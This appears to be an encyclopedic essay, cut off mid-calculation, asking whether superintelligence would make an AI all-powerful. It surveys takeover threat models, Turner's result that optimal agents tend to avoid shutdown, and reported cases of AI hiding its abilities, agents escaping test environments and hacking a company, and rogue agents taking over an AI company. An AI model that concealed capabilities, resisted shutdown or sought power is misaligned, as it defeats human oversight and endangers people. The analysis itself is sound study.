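# Whether superior intelligence would give an AI unlimited power

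## The question and the argument it tests

Discussions of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on what an AI could do if it thought far better than people do. Even a brilliant person has limits. A great physicist still has to wait for laboratory time, needs other people's money and can lose a dispute. People disagree about whether an AI far more capable than any person would be limited too. It might resemble the physicist, only much better. Or, past some level of ability, the limits might stop mattering, and the AI would be all-powerful for every practical purpose.

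Writers call such an AI a superintelligence, meaning one that far exceeds humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. The definition requires breadth, so the chess program Stockfish is not a superintelligence even though it beats every human player. But the definition does not imply omnipotence. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Even he points out in *Superintelligent*, a 2016 reference entry, that a superintelligence cannot beat a careful human at tic-tac-toe, because perfect play only earns a draw. In a real game that it badly wanted to win, it might sabotage the opponent instead, but it would need a way to reach the opponent, with nobody in between able to stop it.

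Which precautions are worth taking depends on whether an AI would be all-powerful or only far more capable than any person. No password, locked laboratory, army or rival AI would make any difference against an all-powerful AI, so safety would depend entirely on not building it or on getting its aims right. If the AI only thinks far better than people, any of those defences might stop it, slow it down or force it into the open, and it becomes worth asking which ones would and for how long. It would also be a mistake to assume that an AI with limited power is safe, because one that falls well short of omnipotence could still kill a great many people.

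### The argument in four premises

The step from "it will think far better than we do" to "it will be able to do whatever it wants" is easier to examine with its parts laid out:

1. The AI will reason better than any human.
2. Better reasoning finds plans that work for almost any aim.
3. The AI has, or can get, the means to carry those plans out.
4. People cannot or will not stop it.

Therefore the AI can do whatever it wants.

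Few writers give all four. In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), the critic Maciej Cegłowski rebuilt the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case from six premises, all about how a fast, self-improving mind could come to exist. Disaster follows directly from these, with no premise about materials, access or opposition. In an older numbered argument on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander covered the step from intelligence to power in one line: AI far above the human level will eventually "so overpower humanity" that human survival depends on its goals. Katja Grace made the link explicit in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which set out the standard case to look for flaws in it. In that case, AI systems come to control the future because their far greater intelligence makes power and resources more available to them than to people.

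Premise 2 is the most ambiguous part of the argument. A plan that "works" can mean one that would succeed if the AI had everything the plan calls for. A person can know exactly how to build a reactor without having any uranium, so on this weaker reading premises 3 and 4 need their own evidence. On a stronger reading, the plan also covers getting the uranium and fooling the inspectors, and premises 3 and 4 follow from premise 2. People who find the conclusion obvious tend to have the stronger reading in mind.

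How the obstacles combine also matters. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026), who once commanded a US Army attack helicopter company, considers whether an AI could seize military power. He grants that no single obstacle is insurmountable, which makes it easy to dismiss each one as something an all-powerful superintelligence could overcome. But he argues that having to overcome all of them makes the worst outcomes improbable. MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's position, argues instead that a superintelligence could prepare many attempts at once and would need only one to succeed.

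Both pieces of arithmetic are sound. In an invented example, a plan with five hurdles, each with an even chance of stopping it, succeeds about 3 percent of the time (1/32). If the AI has twenty such plans, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or about 47 percent. That figure assumes the plans fail independently. They would not if every plan needed the same thing, such as factories that nobody had given the AI, or if the first failure led people to switch it off. The AI's overall chance of success therefore depends a good deal on how many hurdles the plans share.

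Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion claims slightly more than they support. "Almost any aim" still leaves some aims out of reach, and the premises don't specify how long the AI would take to achieve the others.

An AI's abilities lead to harm only if the AI has harmful aims or someone uses it for harmful ends. An AI is misaligned when its aims conflict with what its makers or the public want. It can be misaligned without bearing anyone ill will. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) give the example of a robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to get them as quickly as possible. Misuse does not require misalignment, since an obedient AI can serve a murderous owner. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger is the raw power superintelligence would confer, and that people who find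 a rogue AI implausible mistakenly dismiss the whole risk.

### Who holds what

One group holds that intelligence is nearly enough. According to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of work every week. It concedes that experiments would not speed up in proportion, but expects very good thinkers to need fewer of them. Bostrom lists "cognitive superpowers" such as hacking, manipulating people, making money and designing weapons. On this view, premises 3 and 4 largely follow from the first two. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction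 above 90 percent if governments do not step in.

One can accept much of this argument and be less sure. According to the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. In autumn 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker, a long-standing sceptic, to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined and replied in print. His main example is the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI spreads factories and solar panels around human settlements for three months and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The AI gets its opportunity by first seeming safe and curing most diseases, so even in this story it relies partly on human trust as well as its intelligence.

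Narayanan and Kapoor think the focus should be on power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence, and that people can withhold power. They split the feared sequence into two causal steps, from rising capability to power and from power to loss of human control. They argue that people who fear superintelligence have given up on blocking the first step and focus instead on alignment, which means giving a powerful AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on blocking the first step. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising without limit, but they would give each system only the access its task requires, monitor it, and require it to perform well in minor jobs before giving it important ones.

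They dispute premise 3, and to some extent premise 1, because they see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. Their case is weaker because they leave out military AI, which is a large exclusion. Steckler's essay partly fills that gap. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of the roughly $400 million of equipment in his charge, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. This is evidence about today's army, and he gives separate reasons for expecting the army to change slowly.

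In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity even if they were only about as capable as skilled people. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it. He compares them to a vast population of capable humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. His argument relies on the AIs' numbers and speed and does not need Premise 1. He admits that people could try to unplug the servers, but doubts that this would hold back so large a population for long. He also assumes from the start that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it. A reader who expects the copies to work for rival owners, or to report on one another, can accept his numbers but reject his conclusion.

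Others expect people to hand the power over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture through ordinary incentives, with no hostile AI and no sudden leap in ability. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, makes a related claim in a paper quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2025). He argues that a tool gives power to its user, but that AI will take more power away from people as it becomes more autonomous. On this view, premise 3 is true because people make it true, and premise 4 is true because stopping would mean giving up too much or because nobody wants to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy addresses this only if institutions keep choosing to apply it.

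The views overlap. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whom Steckler quotes, describes a sequence in which companies pass more and more work to AI agents, a rogue group of agents comes to run an AI company, and governments and armies that depend on the company's systems then lose hard power to the agents. In this sequence, the agents gain power through delegation, numbers and some cunning.

### What AI can do in December 2026

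In 2026 AI systems solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics that carry a million dollars each. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that one was the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic proved with the company's model Claude. AI systems also found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. They can finish programming jobs that would take a person a full working day. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that in February Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Results are weaker where success is hard to check. When the testing organisation METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI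 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Real work is also messier than benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks run to 33 times the task length that OpenAI observes in its own work. Agents have broken out of test environments and hacked companies, but no AI controls a government, an army or human affairs at large.

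Some people doubt that current methods will make premise 1 true. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that enlarging today's language models will not be enough. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", like that summer's attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents from an OpenAI hacking test. Recent progress in AI should make sceptics more cautious. Williams, who is sympathetic to them, recalls that in 2022 a panel of forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025.

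All sides would expect no AI takeover to have happened yet, so the absence of one does not favour the sceptics or anyone else. Yudkowsky and MIRI tie the danger to superintelligence, which does not exist yet, and they add that a superintelligent adversary would hide its abilities until it could strike decisively. Karnofsky's scenario starts with an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a remote worker can, and METR's results on judgment suggest that today's models cannot yet do this. On the handover view, the process is in its early stages, and control does not visibly change hands on any single day. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge throughout.

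Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found the same pattern among experts. They used language models to extract the chains of reasoning behind opinions voiced on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk, and compared the optimistic chains with the pessimistic ones. Opposing speakers differed in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, but rarely about current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree on the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the finding fits the four premises well. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would be strong evidence of how well it can reason but poor evidence about premise 3, because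 a proof needs neither materials nor anyone's permission.

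## Intelligence, capability and power defined

An AI that proves theorems reasons well, and most people would call it intelligent. Whether that also makes it powerful depends partly on what "intelligent" means. The best-known formal definition comes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) takes experts' informal definitions of human intelligence, identifies what they have in common and expresses it mathematically. In words, it defines intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Legg and Hutter also examined more than 70 other definitions.

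Their formula is a weighted sum with one term for each environment μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. A person pressing buttons would qualify.
- μ is an environment. It takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, and the rewards define the goal. In one example the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar when it is right. With fair coins it does best by guessing "one" every time.
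- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The total can never exceed 1.
- E contains every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description.
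- Υ(π) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

The environments have to be weighted because a plain average over infinitely many of them is impossible. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

The score depends heavily on breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it would get almost no reward outside chess. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward and repeats them would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Hutter, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, because no program can compute K in general.

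Legg and Hutter distinguish intelligence from success on a particular occasion. They imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note after a "yes" and loses it after a "no". By the thirteenth note any intelligent player is saying "yes" every time, but this time the man shoots anyone who says "yes". A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. The intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed given what the player knows, even if it fails.

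### How the definition gets stretched

People tend to remember the short definition of intelligence, which is the ability to achieve one's goals. This makes "more intelligence brings more power" true almost by definition, because power also roughly means getting what one wants. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the short definition in conversation, the other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

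Intelligence can be defined to include success at getting things done in the world, but then good reasoning is not enough to show that a system has it. Proving a hard theorem is evidence of intelligence in the narrow sense of good reasoning, but a system would need intelligence in the wide sense to take over a country. An argument that uses one word for both can move from the first to the second without giving any evidence for premise 3, that the AI has or can get the means to carry out its plans.

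The full formula doesn't support the inference from intelligence to power either. Υ is a weighted sum over all environments, and the world that people live in is at most one of them. If describing that world takes a thousand bits or more, its weight is at most 2^(−1000), and an agent could do terribly in it without any noticeable loss of score. In some environments, an agent's actions also make no difference to its reward. Legg and Hutter describe one that always gives the maximum reward, so an agent that does nothing does as well as any other. In an environment that always gives zero, even AIXI would get zero. A high Υ means that an agent makes good use of the opportunities it has, which may be very few.

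Patel thinks that power in the real world comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. A reader replied that an AI might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and run thousands of copies all working towards the same ends. That may be right, but it is a prediction about what such a system could do, and it needs its own evidence however intelligence is defined.

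Reasoning ability is how well a system works out what is true and which actions would bring about a given result. Capability is what a system can accomplish on a task when it has the tools, access and information the task assumes. Power is the ability to change one's surroundings as one wishes, and it depends on position and resources as well as reasoning. A surgeon locked out of the operating theatre reasons as well as ever and would score just as well on a test of surgery, but she has no power to save the patient inside.

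### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor, who define power in much the same way, support the distinction with human history. Modern people differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge, tools and technology enable them to alter the planet's climate. By the standards of people without technology, modern humans are already "superintelligent".

Humanity's knowledge and tools came from human reasoning, accumulated over thousands of years and shared among billions of people. This history shows that power can grow enormously while reasoning ability stays roughly constant, but it doesn't show that a large increase in reasoning ability would bring little power.

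The argument that capability leads to power, and power to loss of control, can fail at either step. Deep Blue was extremely capable at chess and gained no power from it. An elected president has a lot of power, but voters can still take it away.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write "effective power" as a function of cognitive capability, autonomy, access to resources, delegated authority, and coordination with other systems and people. The surrounding institutions and controls affect all five. They don't specify the form of the function, so it is more useful as a checklist than as an equation. They also don't treat every item as necessary. An AI with no authority can still influence a person who has some, and a fairly limited system can matter a great deal if enough people rely on it.

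The value of a resource also depends on what others have. The political theorist Peter Morriss called it a fallacy to equate power with resources. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that there is no fallacy if one measures resources relative to what others have. A bidder with a million dollars can win an auction against people with half a million each, but not against someone with two million. The same is true of reasoning ability when it is used to compete with others. An AI that predicts share prices slightly better than everyone else can make a fortune, but not if every other trader has a copy of it.

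### Power over people

Much of what an AI could do to the world, it would do by influencing people, and political scientists have defined what it means to have power over people. In 1957 Robert Dahl proposed in *The Concept of Power* that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By this definition, a policeman who sends traffic down a side street has power over the drivers. Dahl would have none if he stood on a street corner and commanded them to keep to the right, because they were going to do that anyway.

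Dahl quantified this. Let p₁ be the probability that B does the thing when A acts, and p₂ the probability when A does not. A's power is then M = p₁ − p₂. Suppose a student has a 1 percent chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99 percent chance if Dahl threatens to fail him. Then M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If a polite request leaves the chance at 1 percent, Dahl has no power over the student's reading through polite requests. M is negative when A's action makes B less likely to do the thing, as with a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn.

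Two of Dahl's conditions for power matter for AI. First, A must have some connection to B, so an AI that cannot reach a person, directly or through others, has no power over that person. Second, A must have a base, such as money, office or charm, which has no effect until A uses it. Dahl also doubted that power can always be measured on a single scale. He could get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought there was no answer to which of them had more power. Similarly, an AI might have great power over programmers and none over generals, and adding the two up would be arbitrary.

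The political theorist Steven Lukes argued that power is hard to see when it is most effective. The obvious form of power is winning an open dispute. A less obvious form, which other critics of Dahl had already pointed out, is controlling which questions come up for decision. Lukes added a third, shaping what people want so that they never object. An AI that drafts a minister's briefing papers could have all three forms of power without ever disobeying an order. Dahl's formula still applies in principle, since one can ask how likely the minister's decision would have been with different papers, but in practice nobody can observe what the minister would have decided.

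Getting one's way is not always a sign of power. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses a proposal that people who get what they want without trying are lucky, not powerful. If a company always follows an AI's recommendations, the AI may have a lot of influence, or it may be recommending what the managers were going to do anyway.

### Measuring position

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave power over one's surroundings a formal definition. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another, sometimes by chance. A goal is a reward function R, which gives each state a number. V*(s) is the most reward that the best possible plan could expect to collect from state s onwards, with each further step into the future discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The power that a state offers is

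POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over many possible goals R, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing just because the future is long. The result is the average future value the agent could obtain, across many goals it might have.

A simple case shows how much an agent's power depends on its position. Suppose the agent must now move to one of n final states and stay there for ever. Each state's reward is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A perfect planner picks the state with the largest reward, so its power is the expected value of the largest of n such numbers. The chance that all n fall below x is xⁿ, so the expected maximum is the area under the curve 1 − xⁿ between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or n/(n + 1). The same planner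 can therefore expect a reward of 0.5 in a position with one final state open to it and 0.9 in a position with nine.

It is also possible to hold the position fixed and change the planner. Turner and colleagues point out that some course of action would lead any given person to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win the lottery. So they give a second version of the measure, which replaces the best plan there is with the best plan the agent knows about. Applied to the simple case above, the two versions give these figures:

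| Who chooses | One final state open | Nine final states open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone choosing at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A planner that knows how to reach at most three states | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A perfect planner | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Luck alone gives a figure of 0.5. The figure rises above that only when both reasoning and position improve. It stays at 0.5 down the left-hand column, where only reasoning improves, and across the top row, where only position improves.

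An agent can also use its reasoning to improve its position. Suppose the agent with one final state is in a cell, and a door leads to a hall with nine more. A patient planner, with γ close to 1, now has ten final states within reach and can expect 10/11, or about 0.91. If someone locks the door, the figure falls back to 0.5. People who think intelligence is nearly enough expect a superintelligence to find some way to reach more states, perhaps one its keepers overlooked, while their opponents expect people to keep the important routes blocked. Both views are consistent with the mathematics, so the disagreement is about which states a real AI could reach.

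One limit of the measure is that it depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal were to sit in a cell, an agent confined to one would score highly. The measure also treats other people only as part of how the world responds to the agent's actions. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when an agent that gains power takes it away from others.

Turner and colleagues used the measure to prove that in many environments, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most goals make it best for the agent to keep its options open and avoid being shut down. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends this result from perfect planners to a wide range of other decision-makers. Both results concern whether an agent would benefit from seeking power, not how much it would succeed in getting. Turner and colleagues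 also warn that their theorem does not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power at all.

### Three senses of "all-powerful"

Philosophers of religion have argued about unlimited power for centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* entry, Descartes seems to have thought that an omnipotent being could bring about anything, even the impossible. Aquinas and Maimonides found this incoherent, because anything someone could bring about would not be impossible. Many philosophers instead define omnipotence as "maximal power", meaning that no being could have more power overall. This definition is comparative, so there may still be things that even the most powerful being cannot do.

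In discussions of AI, "all-powerful" can mean able to do anything logically possible, able to do anything physics allows, or impossible for humans to stop.

Hardly anyone believes that an AI would be all-powerful in the first sense. Faster-than-light travel, for example, involves no known contradiction, but physics appears to forbid it. Serious writers reject the second sense too. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, expect that machine intelligence could go well beyond the human level, but they write that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" because physics and the theory of computation both set limits. They add that progress far past the human level would not guarantee a cure for ageing or a way to upload human brains.

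Neither concession makes people safer, because an AI could be impossible to stop without having an unusual range of abilities. Whether it can be stopped also depends on the people opposing it. A large enough asteroid on course for Earth would be impossible to stop with today's technology, even though it can do nothing but fall. Similarly, an AI that could not cure ageing or build a starship could still be beyond human control. Premise 4 of the argument, that people cannot or will not stop the AI, uses "all-powerful" in this third sense. The argument does not claim that a superintelligence could exceed the speed of light, so a sceptic who shows that it could not has not refuted the argument.

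The third sense is vague until we specify what is to be stopped, when, and by whom. An AI might be easy to switch off in its first month but very hard to switch off two years later, once hospitals and power stations depend on it. People might be able to keep it from seizing an army but not from leaking a secret. The Stanford entry describes a puzzle in which one omnipotent being tries to move a feather while another tries to hold it still. Neither succeeds, so it seems that neither can be omnipotent. Two rival AIs could block each other in the same way while both remained beyond human control. People would then be safe only from things the AIs disagreed about.

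### Four hard cases

A genius put in solitary confinement loses power but not intelligence, because Υ measures performance across all environments and a prison cell is only one of them. Turner and colleagues use a physically restrained person as their example of someone with little power. Dahl's account requires a connection through which one person can affect another, and the prisoner has none. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formula, "power is ability plus opportunity", and the prisoner has only the ability. If the genius can talk to a guard, there is a connection, and how much power it brings depends on the guard. An AI on a computer with no network and no users is much like the prisoner in solitary confinement, while one that talks to millions of customers a day has many connections through which it could affect people.

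The dull heir to a throne has the opposite problem, and the definitions disagree about him. If the army marches when the new king tells it to, he has great power over people, however poorly he reasons. But he may not know which orders would get him what he wants. In the table above, he would be the random chooser with nine states open to him, who does no better than chance. If his ministers decide everything and bring him papers to sign, he doesn't even have power over people, since the same things would happen without him. He might still be content with the results, and on the proposal that Lukes and Haglund discuss, that would make him lucky.

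A test of capability can provide much of what an AI would otherwise have to obtain for itself. A chess engine wins when it is given a board, a set of rules and an opponent who has agreed to play. Legg and Hutter observe that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. The engine has no power beyond the game, though a person could use one to cheat in a tournament and win the prize money. Similarly, if a benchmark gives an AI a working laptop and a clear task, the score is a poor guide to how the AI would manage without them.

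A corporation is more capable than any of its employees, since no single person could design and build an airliner. It still falls short of superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues describe it. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would do the work perhaps ten times faster. Yet a large corporation has far more power than a newly built superintelligence would have without money, staff or legal standing. The corporation owns factories and pays thousands of people to follow its instructions. It is not all-powerful in the third sense, since courts can break it up and its workers can leave.

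The superintelligence would not need to build up the same power itself if it could come to direct the corporation. Dahl describes a company whose president announces each new policy and is immediately obeyed by the top officials. Every one of those policies turns out to have come from the head of the sales department, who therefore holds the power the president appears to have. If the head of sales were in turn passing on an AI's drafts, and would have passed on different ones had the AI written them, much of that power would belong to the AI, even though the company's organisation chart would be unchanged.

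## Clever people, and how an AI differs from them

People who doubt that intelligence brings power often point out that presidents, generals and billionaires are rarely the cleverest people in their countries, and that most of the cleverest people work for somebody else. A list of geniuses who changed the world proves little, because it leaves out equally clever people who changed nothing. By this reasoning, an AI that outthinks everybody might still end up working for someone else. Researchers have measured how closely intelligence and success go together among people, so we can check part of this objection.

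### Intelligence and success among people

Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means the two rise together perfectly. People in such samples often hold their jobs partly because they are clever, which narrows the range of scores and lowers the measured correlation. Correcting for this raised it to 0.27.

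To see how little that is, take someone four standard deviations above average in intelligence. That is an IQ of 160, which about one person in 30,000 reaches. If the relationship is a straight line, the person's expected leadership score, also in standard deviations, is the correlation times the intelligence score:

0.27 × 4 = 1.08

On a normal curve, about one person in seven scores more than 1.08 standard deviations above the average. So someone who reasons better than 30,000 other people would, on average, lead only about as well as the best leader in a group of seven, or in a group of five if we use the uncorrected figure of 0.21.

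The relationship may not be a straight line at all. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that a leader can be too clever for the group. Followers stop understanding a leader whose reasoning is too far above theirs, but a leader who is not clever enough attracts challenges from members who are cleverer. One version of his theory amounts to this formula:

influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

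Here z is how many standard deviations the leader scores above the group's average, and Φ(z) is the share of the group that scores below the leader. The first bracket is the share of the group within one standard deviation below the leader, who can understand what the leader says. The second is the share who score higher than the leader and might object. The difference peaks at 0.19, when z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2. At z = 4 it is about 0.001, because hardly anyone could either understand the leader or object.

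Simonton later tested the idea with Antonakis and House in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017). They studied 379 middle managers, mostly from multinational companies, and gave 171 of them a 12-minute intelligence test. About eight colleagues rated each manager anonymously. Ratings for most of the good leadership styles rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell, and the slope was clearly negative by about 128. The theory had predicted a peak at about 124.

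Given the average and spread of the scores, only ten or fifteen of the 171 managers would have scored high enough to show the downward part of the curve. The ratings also measure how managers come across, which can differ from how well they do. Antonakis and colleagues quote an earlier psychologist's remark that the crowd "prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". They also mention research in which the more brilliant American presidents seem to have performed better in office but won election by the narrowest margins.

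The theory also assumes that clever leaders do not simplify what they say, either because it would sound condescending or because their cleverer listeners would think less of them. A chatbot may not face this limit, because it talks to each person separately and can suit each explanation to the listener.

Sweden has much better data on who gets the top jobs, because for decades its armed forces tested nearly every young man at about 18. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched the results of 1.3 million men with records of who ran companies between 2004 and 2010. The typical head of a large company was in the top 17 percent of the population for cognitive ability. That is well above average, but a school class of thirty would have about five pupils at that level. A psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to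 take responsibility predicted who became a chief executive better than the cognitive test did, and taller men were also more likely to get the job.

When Adams and colleagues combined cognitive ability, the psychologist's rating and height, the typical head of a large company ranked in the top 5 percent. But managers who ranked higher than that and did not get such a job in those seven years outnumbered the heads of large companies by more than a hundred to one.

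Politics looks similar, though intelligence seems to help somewhat more there. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests to study Swedish candidates for local councils and parliament. Politicians scored higher than the population, and the average rose at each step from failed council candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Some economic models predict the opposite, because less able people give up less by leaving their old jobs for politics. Family advantage doesn't explain the result, since the politicians also outscored their own brothers. But Swedish parties choose the order of the names on their lists, so the results may reflect what parties look for more than what voters like.

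Studies conflict on whether cognitive ability keeps rising with pay among top earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that among 59,000 Swedish men, ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at one standard deviation above average. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024), which covered more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, found that ability rose fastest among the highest earners.

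The blog Marginal Revolution, in *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), linked the Nordic result to its co-author's view that the very top performers in almost any field are extremely smart. The measured gap is more modest than that view suggests, since the top 1 percent of Finnish and Norwegian earners scored on average one standard deviation above the median earner, close to the level in Sweden. The two teams disagree much more about the shape of the curve near the top than about how clever the people there are. Bratsberg and colleagues also found that some very clever men earned very little, while hardly any top earner had a very low score.

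### How far the human evidence reaches

These studies are evidence against the claim that intelligence is nearly enough for power among people. They are much weaker evidence about an AI, partly because people differ so little from one another. The Swedish test sorts men into nine bands and gives everyone in the top 4 percent the same mark, so it cannot distinguish a good engineer from the best mathematician of his generation. IQ itself ranks people against other people, none of whom would rank as high as a superintelligence. A coach could not use the link between height and points scored in a basketball league to predict how a player four metres tall would do. For the same reason, multiplying 0.27 by a very large number would not show how powerful an AI would be.

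Many clever people also do not want power. Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest, according to Science Norway, that many of Sweden's cleverest workers may not think a chief executive's pay is worth the pressure and uncertainty. An AI with an ambitious aim might not be put off so easily. But reluctance explains only part of the gap, because the hundredfold surplus of better-qualified people in the Swedish data consisted of managers, who had already chosen a career in management. Most of them would have failed to get the top job however much they wanted it, because there are only so many large companies and the cleverest candidates compete with one another.

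A weak correlation can still make a big difference at the extremes. If intelligence and leadership both follow normal curves and have a correlation of 0.27, about 17 percent of people with an IQ of 160 would be in the top 2.3 percent for leadership, about seven times the rate in the whole population. The effect was similar but smaller in Sweden, where men in the top 4 percent for cognitive ability held 17 percent of the top jobs in large companies.

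All of this concerns individuals trying to win a post or a following. An AI would differ from a clever person in more than reasoning ability.

### What an AI has that no clever person has

Genewein and colleagues list the ways an AI differs from a person because it is software. The most important is probably that it can be copied. Training a second surgeon as good as a hospital's best one takes fifteen years, and the new surgeon will have different strengths. To duplicate an AI, including everything it has learned, a company needs only another computer. The company can also pause or restart a copy, or run ten thousand copies for an afternoon.

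AIs also differ from clever people in speed. Today's language models can read several books in seconds. More computing power can make an AI think faster or follow more lines of thought at once, although each addition may help less than the one before. An AI can keep far more in mind than a person and remember much of what is on the internet.

People share what they know slowly, by talking and writing, and lose a good deal of it. Identical AIs can share it directly, by exchanging the adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings. Genewein and colleagues caution that studying a record of someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn how to decide. A copy that sees only what another copy did may not find out what would have happened if the other had acted differently.

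An AI does not retire or die as people do. If its computer fails, its operators can restore it on another. An organisation loses a lot of unwritten knowledge whenever an experienced employee leaves, but an AI could in principle keep everything it had learned. It would also be better suited to long plans, since few people can wait forty years for an opportunity and still be in good health when it comes.

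Some of these strengths may have drawbacks. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people think well partly because they communicate slowly. A person who can take in and pass on only a little information has to build a compact picture of how the world and other people work, while a machine that can take in everything may never need to. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems at least some of the ideas in that human picture, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether that is enough.

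### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky's 2022 estimate of several hundred million copies relies on the fact that developing an AI takes far more computing than running it. He measures computing in floating-point operations, which are single sums such as one multiplication, and takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training the first AI able to do a remote worker's job takes 10³⁰ operations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. Then:

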